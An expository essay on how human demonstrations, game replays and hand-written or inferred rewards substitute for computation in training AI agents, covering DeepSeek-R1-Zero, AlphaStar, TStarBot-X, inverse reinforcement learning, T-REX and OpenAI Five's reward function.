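When a task fails one of these conditions, a developer can sometimes compensate with another kind of human input, such as the Minecraft milestones or the hand-shaped reward for OpenAI Five, an agent that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 without demonstrations. Demonstrations can still be the more efficient choice. In DeepMind's test, AlphaStar did far worse without human data.

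### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran something like the AlphaGo Zero experiment on a language model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. They took a pre-trained model and gave it reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar problems, using a program to score the final answers. During training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, according to the revised version of the paper. Its answers also became longer, and it learned to go back and check its work.

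R1-Zero also mixed languages within an answer and was hard to read. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added thousands of worked examples at the start and several later stages of training, and the AIME score rose only slightly, to 79.8 per cent. Judged by this test, the examples mainly made the answers easier to read. R1-Zero's reward depended on the final answer and did not favour explanations that a person could follow, which is a milder form of the Diplomacy problem.

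AlphaGo Zero began from random weights, whereas both DeepSeek models began from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly human text. That text included a vast number of explanations of how to solve problems. DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from other AI systems.

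R1-Zero depended on pre-training to earn rewards, as OpenAI's agent depended on the Minecraft videos. A model that picked each token at random from 100,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer once in $10^{50}$ attempts. DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6 per cent of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning. If every problem were equally hard for it, sixteen attempts at one would include a correct answer about 93 per cent of the time, but the problems vary, and it may never have solved some of them.

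It is less clear how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it learned from human text. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions, giving each many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that training had mostly made existing solutions more reliable. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that much longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions that the base model did not find in any number of attempts tested. The first result may therefore reflect short training runs, but both studies started with models trained on human text.

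### Language models that set their own tasks

R1-Zero still relied on people for its problems and answers. Several projects in 2025 tried to remove those as well.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write small programming puzzles and then solve them. Each puzzle required the model to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct a program from examples, and a Python interpreter checked the answer. The model's reward for writing a puzzle was $1-\bar r$, where $\bar r$ was its average success rate at solving that puzzle, or zero if it always failed. This favored puzzles that were hard but solvable. Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input. The trained models slightly outperformed comparable ones that had learned from tens of thousands of human-selected problems.

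*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did not use an interpreter. One copy of a model wrote mathematics questions, another answered each one several times, and the most common answer counted as correct. Performance improved, but the share of those answers that were right fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds. The questions were getting harder while the checker was only as good as the model, so it isn't clear how long this process can continue.

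Other projects relied on an outside source to check the model's work. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models by self-play on simple games, and training only on a simplified version of poker raised one model's average score on mathematics tests by 8.6 points. *SPICE* (2025) had a model write questions from a collection of documents and then answer them without seeing the documents. *Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) had one agent insert bugs into real software projects for another to repair.

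| Project | What people didn't have to supply | What they still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | Problems, answers, worked solutions | Pre-training data, a programming language and its interpreter |
| *R-Zero* | Problems, answers, worked solutions | Pre-training data |
| *SPIRAL* | Problems and expert games | Pre-training data, the rules of the games |
| *SPICE* | Questions and worked solutions | Pre-training data, a large collection of documents |
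| *Self-Play SWE-RL* | Bug reports, and tests written for them | Pre-training data, real software written by people |

These gains are harder to interpret because many of the experiments used Alibaba's Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that one Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Some of the apparent learning from self-made tasks may therefore be the model getting better at using what it learned in pre-training. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards, so a good replication would test several families.

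### What a demonstration teaches and what a reward teaches

Even if reinforcement learning can do without worked examples, one reason developers still use them may be that examples provide far more information for the same amount of computation. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes this case in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

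Picking out one token from a vocabulary of around 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. A model that already predicts text well can guess much of this from context, so Ord estimates that each new token teaches it at most about 3 bits for most of pre-training. A pass or fail at the end of an episode provides at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where $p$ is the agent's chance of passing. This reaches 1 bit when the agent passes half the time. At a 1 per cent success rate it is 0.08 bits, and if the agent never passes it is zero. An opponent of equal strength keeps $p$ near one half automatically, and the reward for puzzle authors in *Absolute Zero* is an attempt to get something similar for problems that have no opponent.

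If an episode takes 10,000 tokens, which Ord considers reasonable for the reasoning models of early 2025, it provides 1 bit of information, while pre-training on that many tokens provides up to 30,000. The ratio grows as agents take on longer tasks, reaching about three million to one for an agent that works through a million tokens before anyone checks the result.

Go allows a similar comparison. AlphaGo's human archive has about 184 positions per game. With about 250 legal moves in each position, a recorded move carries up to 8 bits, so the moves of one game carry up to about 1,500 bits, while its result carries 1. The value network that memorised its training games had too little information because it learned from results. AlphaGo Zero avoided this shortage by using search to produce a full set of move preferences in every position, so its detailed training signal came from simulations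 instead of human games.

Ord stresses that these are upper limits. Models don't absorb all the information available, partial credit can provide more than one bit, and some bits matter more than others. Whether a solution worked is always relevant, while the exact wording of a careless internet comment is hard to predict and nearly useless. DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows how much this difference can matter. It trained for 10,400 steps on 512 attempts each, so the verdicts on its answers contained at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. Pre-training had provided several terabytes, by Ord's estimate of 3 bits a token. Yet the verdicts were enough to raise the model's score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, presumably because most of the skill was already there and the rewards only had to select it.

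Ord suspects that relying on reinforcement learning will give models a narrower range of abilities. Reinforcement learning makes a system very good at what it practises, whereas pre-training taught models thousands of things that nobody had planned to teach them. DeepMind's early Atari agents usually got worse at one game when they trained on another. In SPIRAL, training on poker improved performance in mathematics, which is a small piece of evidence against Ord's view, though the doubts about Qwen apply here too.

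One reply to the inefficiency argument is that a developer only has to do the inefficient search for solutions once. A model can make many attempts at a problem, a checker can discard the failures, and the successful attempts become demonstrations for the next model. DeepSeek did this with about 600,000 reasoning examples. When it tested both methods on a model with 32 billion parameters, large-scale reinforcement learning brought the model to 47.0 per cent on the AIME, while imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1 brought it to 72.6 per cent. Demonstrations saved a great deal of computation, and no person had to write them. But the stronger model had to exist first, and the method only works where a checker can tell good attempts from bad ones.

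For tasks with a reliable checker, a shortage of human demonstrations would mostly increase the computation needed for training, which might not matter to a developer with a thousand times more of it. But for writing, negotiation and other work that people have to understand or accept, more computation alone doesn't produce the missing information.

### Robots

Robots are harder to train without demonstrations, because a physical arm can't practise a thousand times faster than real time and it breaks things when it fails. Robots have learned to walk in simulation without demonstrations, but simulation is less reliable for handling cloth, food or cables. There is also no archive of recorded robot actions comparable to the text on the web, so developers mostly pay people to steer robots by hand. The DROID project (2024) needed 50 people and a year to collect 350 hours. Physical Intelligence,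 an American start-up, trained its $\pi_0$ model in 2024 on about 10,000 hours. In November 2025 another company, Generalist AI, claimed 270,000 hours for its GEN-0 model and said it was adding 10,000 a week. At 2,000 hours per person per year, that total is 135 person-years of work, which a well-funded company can afford. It is still very little experience compared with what a language model gets from text, and nobody yet knows how much a general-purpose robot would need.

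## Rewards computed or inferred from human play

AlphaStar copied human games at the start of its training, then earned extra reward during reinforcement learning for resembling them. Its main reward was for winning, and its designers chose the formulas for the extra rewards, so the agent did not infer its goals from the replays. Other researchers have tried to infer a reward function from human behaviour, which is a harder problem and requires different human input.

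### How AlphaStar used its replays

Vinyals and colleagues trained one policy for each of the three races, or factions, that a player can choose in StarCraft II. Each policy learned to imitate the 971,000 replays, then the 16,000 wins by stronger players. For every player in every replay, the researchers also computed a summary of the player's strategy, called $z$. It consists of the build order, which lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and the cumulative statistics, which record the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present during the game. The policy received $z$ as an extra input, so it learned what someone following that strategy would do next. The researchers blanked out $z$ in a tenth of cases so that the policy also learned to play without it.

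In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the agent received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Rewards were not discounted, so a slow win counted as much as a quick one.

A single reward after thousands of actions gives an agent little information about which strategy is best. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Air units might eventually work better, but building and using them takes a long sequence of correct steps, and an agent that uses them badly will lose more often than before. Trial and error will therefore steer it away from air units long before it can use them well.

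The researchers dealt with this by drawing a $z$ at random from the human games and giving the agent pseudo-rewards for following it. They used two standard distances to measure how closely the agent followed it.

The edit distance between two lists is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Suppose a human player built a Pylon, a Gateway, an Assimilator, a Cybernetics Core and a Stalker, in that order, while the agent built a Pylon, two Gateways, an Assimilator and a Cybernetics Core. Deleting the agent's second Gateway and adding a Stalker at the end makes the lists identical, so the distance is 2. Comparing the lists place by place would give three mismatches, because the extra Gateway shifts every later item by one place. Edit distance suits build orders because it doesn't penalize the agent repeatedly for one early deviation.

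The Hamming distance is that simpler place-by-place count, and it suits the cumulative statistics, where every entry has a fixed position.

| | Zealot | Stalker | Observer | Void Ray | Dark Templar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human game | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent's game | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Here the distance is 2, because the agent never built an Observer and did build a Void Ray. If the entries record only whether something was built, as in this example, an agent that builds one Stalker gets the same entry as an agent that builds thirty.

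The pseudo-rewards favoured small distances, but each type was active only 25 per cent of the time. Throughout reinforcement learning, the agent also paid a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy, much like the human anchor that Diplodocus later used in Diplomacy. Leaving out some technical terms, the agent was trying to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{result}}] + \sum_i w_i b_i\,\mathbb{E}[r_i] - \lambda D(\pi,\pi_{\text{human}}),$$

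where $r_i$ is a pseudo-reward, $w_i$ is its weight, $b_i$ is 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, and $D$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the imitation policy $\pi_{\text{human}}$.

This procedure does not infer a reward function. The replays supplied strategies to copy, but people decided that openings and unit types mattered most in a strategy, and they chose the distance measures. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the statistics required knowledge of the game. An earlier version of AlphaStar used cruder rewards of the same sort. According to DeepMind, an agent might have the goal of beating its opponents while building more of one particular unit.

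This method produces a detailed reward with little human work. The designers chose the statistics and distances once, and a program then computed the reward using existing replays.

The agents trained in a league to keep them from cycling through the same strategies, as can happen in self-play. Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every agent in the league. Nine others, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The exploiters regularly restarted from the imitation policy, so the human games kept supplying starting points throughout the 44 days.

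### Training without the replays

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the human data contributed to AlphaStar by training weaker versions with some or all of that data removed. To save computation, they used one map, one match-up (Protoss against Protoss), $10^{10}$ steps of training, and main agents without exploiters. They rated each version on an Elo scale, where a larger gap means the higher-rated player is more likely to win, and set a bot that never acts at 0.

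| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in bot, Very Easy | 418 |
| Built-in bot, Elite | 603 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and the statistics $z$ | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was closer to the bot that does nothing than to the easiest real opponent in the game. By the paper's formula, a player with a rating lead of $d$ wins with probability

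$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/400}},$$

which gives this agent about a 34 per cent chance against the Very Easy bot. That figure is only rough. The same formula gives the imitation agent a 70 per cent chance against the Elite bot, which such agents actually beat in 87 to 96 per cent of games. The order of the ratings is more trustworthy than the odds that one can calculate from them.

Starting from the imitation policy accounts for most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning then added only 84 points without the penalty, compared with 464 with it. Without the penalty, the agent probably lost much of the variety it had learned from people and settled on a few strategies that happened to be working.

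The statistics $z$, which the researchers added last, contributed 140 points. The agent already had the penalty by then, and $z$ might have contributed more without it. The test also combined two uses of $z$, giving the agent a strategy as input and rewarding it for following that strategy. With the parts added in this order, the rewards computed from human play therefore account for at most 140 of the 1,391 points between the worst version and the best, and copying the players' actions accounts for much more.

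The full AlphaStar system then played anonymously against people on the game's official server. The version trained only by imitation reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84 per cent of ranked players and about the level of a good amateur. After 44 days of league training, the full system's ratings for the three races were between 5,835 and 6,275, above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. Reinforcement learning added over 2,000 rating points without new recordings of human games, although the existing ones still shaped the training.

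These were ordinary ladder matches, and opponents didn't know they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues note that the results don't directly measure how it would do against someone who could play it repeatedly and study its weaknesses.

### Could more computation have replaced the replays?

The comparison above tests training without human data at only one length, $10^{10}$ steps, which is fairly short. At the speed of the main run, that many steps take a little over two days, about a twentieth of the time AlphaStar's main agents spent in the league. We can't tell from the published rating whether the agent without replays was improving slowly or had stopped improving.

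DeepMind wrote that, with so many possible actions and such a late reward, even a strong league would have almost no chance of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge. Two years earlier, *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the game as a research environment, had reported that standard reinforcement learning agents could not beat the easiest built-in bot in the full game.

Self-play probably also helps a beginning agent less in StarCraft than in Go, where every game has a winner. A StarCraft player loses only when all their buildings are destroyed, and two agents acting at random may never achieve that. Once an agent does learn to win, every half-learned alternative looks worse than the first strategy that worked. Running the same algorithm a hundred times longer might only produce an agent that is very good at an early attack.

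But DeepMind's published test does not fully support its judgement. The version without human data had no exploiters to force it out of a narrow style of play. It also had no hand-made pseudo-rewards, so the test compared guidance from replays with almost no guidance. A designer who knows StarCraft could, without recording any games, reward an agent for mining, building an army and trying different units. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 with handcrafted rewards of this general kind.

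People can also simplify the actions an agent chooses from. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) mention in *TStarBot-X* that their group at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had earlier trained a StarCraft agent on high-level actions, each of which stands for a series of ordinary commands, such as those needed to put up a building. That agent, TStarBot1, learned without human replays and beat even the built-in bots that cheat. It came nowhere near AlphaStar's level, but it got well past the point where the version without human data was stuck. Somebody had to write the high-level actions, so the agent relied on human engineering instead of demonstrations.

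No published experiment has trained an AlphaStar-like agent with far more computation and a full league but no human replays. That experiment would be the one to use for a forecast about very large training runs. AlphaStar shows that replays saved an enormous amount of computation, but it doesn't rule out that enough computation could have replaced them.

### Later StarCraft agents

Han and colleagues studied the same tradeoff with much less computation in TStarBot-X. They restricted the agent to one race and one map, trained it to imitate 309,571 replays, and tuned it on 1,500 games by stronger players. They then copied AlphaStar's league as closely as they could, although their system generated new experience at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed.

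The copy failed. In several attempts, its main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days, and the whole league used only a few kinds of units. Han and colleagues suspected that too little exploration was the cause.

The TStarBot-X team's solution was to add more human knowledge. They picked six strategies or units that often appeared in human games and tuned a separate imitation policy for each, which gave the exploiters more varied starting points. They also wrote rules for some critical situations and penalised the main agent for departing from them. For example, the game's instructions tell players that Hydralisks are good against Mutalisks and which buildings are needed to make them. An agent would need a huge number of games to discover this from wins and losses. After 57 days, TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four human players ranked Master or Grandmaster.

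This is some of the best evidence that human input and computation can substitute for each other in StarCraft, since a method that worked with AlphaStar's budget needed extra help from people with a much smaller one. The comparison isn't clean, because the network was also smaller, and Han and colleagues note that having only one race left fewer strategies to discover. The result also doesn't show that the need for replays would disappear at some larger budget.

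Players spend much of a game doing routine things, so their replays contain few examples of rare but important actions. Showing the network those actions more often also raised the imitation agent's win rate against the Elite bot from 68 to 85 per cent, with no additional human games.

Mathieu and colleagues went to the opposite extreme from self-play and trained their agents only on recorded games, without letting them play during training. Each recorded game came with its result and the players' ratings. Many established methods for learning from recorded experience did badly, and some of the resulting agents won no games against the weakest test opponent. The successful agents first learned to imitate players and predict who would win, then used the predictions to choose better actions. The best agent beat AlphaStar's original imitation agent in 90 per cent of games.

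| Agent | Human games | Other human input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 971,000, then 16,000 for tuning | Strategy statistics and distances | Above 99.8 per cent of ranked players |
| TStarBot-X | 309,571, then 1,500 for tuning | Similar statistics, six selected strategies, written rules | Won 35 of 36 games against expert players |
| AlphaStar Unplugged | 1.4 million, with no play during training | Players' ratings | Beat AlphaStar's imitation agent in 90 per cent of games |

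Other strong agents also began by imitating human replays. One is the agent that Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) describe in *SCC*, which beat professional players after training with an order of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar. Another is DI-star, an open-source agent from the Chinese research group OpenDILab. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, claim that their agent, ROA-Star, is superhuman and was trained with orders of magnitude fewer resources than AlphaStar. They gave the exploiters specific goals and taught agents to model their opponents, but they didn't try to remove the human data from training. The reductions in computation therefore apply to training that starts from human replays.

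Recent projects have tried language models instead. These models need no StarCraft replays to start playing, because they were trained on text about the game and can follow a written description of the situation. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) reports that in TextStarCraft II, the first environment built to test them, most of the models tried could beat the built-in bot at level 5, two levels below the Elite bot. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) added a memory system to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and tested it at levels 5 and 6. In one comparison, it won 65 per cent of games, while an earlier method using GPT-4 Turbo won 60 per cent. If both played 40 games, as the experimental design suggests, the gap is two games.

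AlphaStar was far stronger at StarCraft than GPT-4o even before it had done any reinforcement learning. GPT-4o is now an old model, so this is poor evidence about what current models could do. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) offers a harder test, in which language models control individual units and can play each other. If a newer model becomes good at StarCraft this way, it will have learned from a much larger body of human writing, most of it about other things, instead of from replays of the game.

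### Inferring what a player wants

StarCraft's rules define what counts as winning, but for many other tasks, people can perform well and still can't write down what they are aiming for. A good driver balances speed, comfort, the law and the risk of frightening a cyclist, but would struggle to assign a numerical weight to each. With inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer those weights from how the person drives.

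Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a given expert's behaviour. Suppose that the expert chooses action $a^*$ in situation $s$. If the expert is acting optimally, no other action $a$ can lead to something better on average:

$$\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a^*)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s')\ge 0.$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the total discounted reward the expert will collect from there. A reward function fits the expert if it satisfies this condition for every situation and every alternative action.

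Far too many rewards are consistent with an expert's play. If an expert always moves down in the five-cell column described at the beginning, the reward for reaching the bottom could be 1 or 50. The bottom might also be worth nothing, and the expert might be avoiding a penalty at the top. A reward of zero everywhere fits too, since no other move would be better. The shaping terms that designers can add to a reward without changing the best policy make this worse, because any two rewards that differ only by such a term explain the play equally well.

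Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward that makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, while preferring small and simple rewards. This method produces a reward, but the preference for wide margins comes from the researchers and is unrelated to what the expert wants.

The choice of reward matters once the world changes. Suppose the column gains a third option, staying put. Somebody who wants to reach the bottom will still go down, while somebody who only wants to avoid the top can stop in the middle. An agent doesn't need to know which reward is right to repeat the expert's behaviour in the original column, but it does to pursue the same goal in a new place. Watching the expert in several worlds would rule out some of the wrong rewards, but would require more demonstrations.

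A second difficulty is that people make mistakes. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) assumed that people usually choose good options but sometimes choose worse ones. In the simplest case, this makes the probability of a path proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its total reward. A path worth one point more is then about 2.7 times as likely. They used the method to infer the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of GPS records. The drivers produced these demonstrations during their normal work and did not have to state their preferences.

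The reward inferred from human play depends heavily on what is assumed about the player's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that what somebody wants and how they go wrong in pursuing it cannot both be inferred from behaviour alone. A StarCraft player who keeps attacking too early and losing may want to win and be bad at the game. But the same behaviour would come from somebody who wants to lose and is good at it, a perfectly rational person whose only desire is to attack early, or somebody with no preferences who acts out of habit.

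More replays don't help, since all of these explanations predict exactly the same games. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. "This person wants to do whatever they do" needs hardly any description beyond the behaviour itself. A realistic account is usually more complicated because it has to describe a set of goals and a particular pattern of human error.

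People still understand each other because they bring assumptions. We assume that a player on a competitive ladder wants to win, and we can ask if we aren't sure. Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows learning from behaviour in this way, but somebody has to supply the assumptions, and a wrong assumption about human error will turn people's mistakes into goals for the agent.

Inverse reinforcement learning thus removes the need to write a reward function by hand. It still needs demonstrations of each kind of task and someone who can say how demonstrators tend to fail. It usually also needs a lot of computation, because testing a candidate reward involves finding out how an agent pursuing it would behave. A developer with plentiful chips could handle that computation, but more chips would not resolve the ambiguity.

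### Rewarding an agent for passing as the expert

An agent doesn't need the true reward if it only has to behave like the expert. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained two networks against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given situation and action came from the expert. The agent's policy receives more reward when the discriminator assigns a higher probability to its actions.

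With balanced data, the best possible discriminator gives the probability

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are how often the expert and the agent produce that combination. If the expert brakes at an amber light twice as often as the agent does, braking there gets a score of two thirds. Braking therefore earns a good reward, and the agent does more of it. Once the two behave identically, every score is one half and the reward no longer favours anything.

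Unlike a cloned driver, an agent trained this way practises in its environment. If it drifts towards the edge of the road, it gets into situations that the expert rarely visited. The discriminator detects the difference, and the agent learns to avoid those situations. Ho and Ermon found that this method needed far fewer demonstrations than behaviour cloning on several simulated movement tasks. Their experts were programs trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning, so the experiments don't directly measure savings in human time.

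AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards also rewarded the agent for resembling human play, but people chose which statistics to compare and how to measure the distance between them. A discriminator learns which differences distinguish the agent from human players, so an expert doesn't have to make these choices for every game. The new risk is that the discriminator may learn an irrelevant difference. For example, if all the human videos were filmed in the morning, it can learn to recognise morning light.

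Adversarial imitation needs fewer demonstrations and no hand-written reward, but it requires more practice and therefore more computation. Its larger limitation is that the best possible score goes to an agent that is indistinguishable from the demonstrator, so the agent gets no reward for outperforming the people it copies. AlphaStar became better than most of its demonstrators because it had a separate reward for winning.

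### Learning from ranked demonstrations

A collection of mediocre demonstrations contains a clue about how to do better if somebody can put them in order. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used this idea in a method called T-REX. It trains a network to give each situation a reward so that better demonstrations receive higher totals. If demonstration $j$ ranks above demonstration $i$, the training raises

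$$\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}},$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the total predicted rewards. This is the same calculation that developers use to fit reward models to human comparisons.

An agent then uses reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward. Suppose that three drivers finish 10, 20 and 30 miles of a route. An adversarial imitator would copy all three. If the reward network instead learns to score them by distance, it will predict an even higher reward for 40 miles, which none of them managed.

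T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations for each of eight Atari games and beat the best demonstration in seven of them, scoring more than twice as high in four. Ranking the demonstrations took little work, since putting 12 in order settles 66 pairwise comparisons. But the demonstrations came from partly trained agents, and Brown and colleagues ranked them using the games' real scores. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can outperform its demonstrations, but doesn't establish how well people would have produced or ranked them.

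The method works only if what separates mediocre play from bad play also separates excellent play from mediocre play. This is true of distance driven, where farther is better at every skill level. In StarCraft, beginners improve by building more workers, but a player who keeps adding workers and has no army loses. A reward learned from beginners might not show when more workers stop helping, and a capable agent would take the mistake much further than any beginner could.

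The ranking sometimes requires no human judgment. Brown and colleagues also ordered a learner's attempts by time, assuming that later attempts were generally better, and T-REX still learned useful rewards. In a follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), Brown, Goo and Niekum cloned a demonstrator and then made the clone act more and more randomly. They ranked the clone's play by how random it was, assuming that more randomness meant worse play.

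StarCraft's ladder automatically rates nearly every player. Mathieu and colleagues trained their network with the player's rating as an input for each recorded game, then set that input to the highest rating when the network played. This produces better play from an archive of mixed skill without requiring more human time, but it is still imitation. T-REX goes further by turning rankings into a reward that an agent can keep pursuing after it outperforms the best demonstration.

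T-REX can learn from a range of ordinary demonstrations instead of expert ones, but it needs a way to rank them. This could help a great deal where there are many beginners but few experts. It helps much less at the edge of a field, where ranking often means judging which of two unfamiliar approaches is better.

### Inferred rewards for language models

Language models have made these methods newly attractive because people have written much good work that no program can check. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai and Provilkov, 2025) adapts adversarial imitation to such work. One model reasons about a question and writes an answer. A critic sees that answer beside an expert's and tries to identify the expert's. Both improve through reinforcement learning, and the first model is rewarded for fooling the critic.

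The method did better than other methods without a checker on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics problems and poetry. It needs no checker or human raters, but it still needs an expert answer to each training question. It also lets the model practise its reasoning, which ordinary imitation of finished answers does not, since an expert's poem, for example, doesn't come with a record of how the poet arrived at it.

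The reward still depends on resembling the expert. If a model wrote a better but unusual poem, the critic would easily distinguish it from the expert's work. This may matter little in mathematics, because an original proof and a standard one can end in the same answer. In writing, a reward based on resemblance could discourage the improvements that a developer would hope to get from a lot of computation.

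Demonstrations can come from a model instead of a person. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models against a discriminator whose task was to distinguish their answers from a stronger model's. DeepSeek likewise trained a smaller model on R1's solutions.

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models that had already been trained to be less toxic, and tried to recover the reward behind that training. The inferred rewards predicted human preferences with over 80 per cent accuracy, but different reward functions could explain the same behaviour. This is the problem Ng and Russell identified, and it arose here even though the model can produce as many demonstrations as researchers want.

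## Reward functions, tasks and checkers built by people

OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 almost entirely without human games, but its designers still had to define good play by writing a reward function with about twenty hand-chosen terms. In the formula for human work, $a + bK + cN$, this is part of $b$, the work that each task requires. For language-model agents, this kind of work has grown into an industry that earns billions of dollars a year.

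### OpenAI Five's reward

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 steps for the agent. A reward for winning alone would be very sparse. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also rewarded things that human players generally agree are good. These were the main terms:

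| Event | Reward | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining a point of experience | 0.002 | The hero |
| Regaining full health from zero | 2 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
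| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own, and the penalty keeps the total from getting too high. A designer can't set each reward or penalty separately, because a single event often triggers several of them.

The designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the number of minutes played, to prevent later events from dominating the training. A barracks is worth more than victory at the start of a game, but after half an hour it is worth about 1.3, while victory is still worth 5. They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so a hero gained nothing from events that helped both sides equally.

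Another adjustment determined how far teammates shared their rewards. If a hero earned $\rho_i$ and the team's average was $\bar\rho$, the hero received

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho.$$

If one hero earns a reward of 1, the other four earn nothing and $\tau$ is 0.5, the first hero receives 0.6 and the others receive 0.1 each. A low $\tau$ early in training helped each hero learn from its own actions. The designers eventually wanted a $\tau$ of 1, which makes all five heroes pursue the team's success.

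All this took little human time compared with the training. The team wrote the reward function once, from its own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes to it during the ten-month project. The agent trained on it for 180 days.

In a small-scale test, Berner and colleagues removed the extra rewards and trained an agent only on wins and losses. The agent learned to play, which surprised them. It reached a rating of 155 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80 per cent of games. A scripted program that could beat beginners scored about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254. The agent needed much more experience than one trained with the full reward, and the test doesn't show whether it would eventually have caught up.

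AlphaStar without human data did much worse, finishing below the easiest built-in StarCraft bot. Differences between the games may explain part of this. Dota's computer-controlled creeps march on the enemy base by themselves, so a match can probably produce a winner even if all ten heroes act at random. OpenAI also made the game easier to learn by using scripts to buy items, choose the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and control the courier that delivers items. To vary the training games, the scripts sometimes inserted items that people usually buy for a given hero, which was the project's only use of human game data. With this help, learning could start without the hand-made rewards, though they greatly reduced the computation needed.

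After the match against the champions, OpenAI trained a new agent from scratch using the finished code. Training took two months and about a fifth of the original computation, and the new agent won over 98 per cent of its games against the old one. OpenAI had spent much of the original ten months changing the program and keeping up with new versions of Dota. People spent more time finding a training setup that worked than writing the reward function.

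### A reward for the wrong thing

Most other games have no barracks or couriers, so people have to write new reward functions for them. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) describes a small real-time strategy game for testing agents, with a reward modelled on OpenAI Five's. The agent gets 10 for winning, 4 for each combat unit it produces, and 1 for each worker, each valid attack and each unit of resources it harvests. Three combat units therefore earn more than a victory. The researchers chose these weights by hand with very little tuning, and acknowledged that such behaviour could earn an agent more reward than winning.

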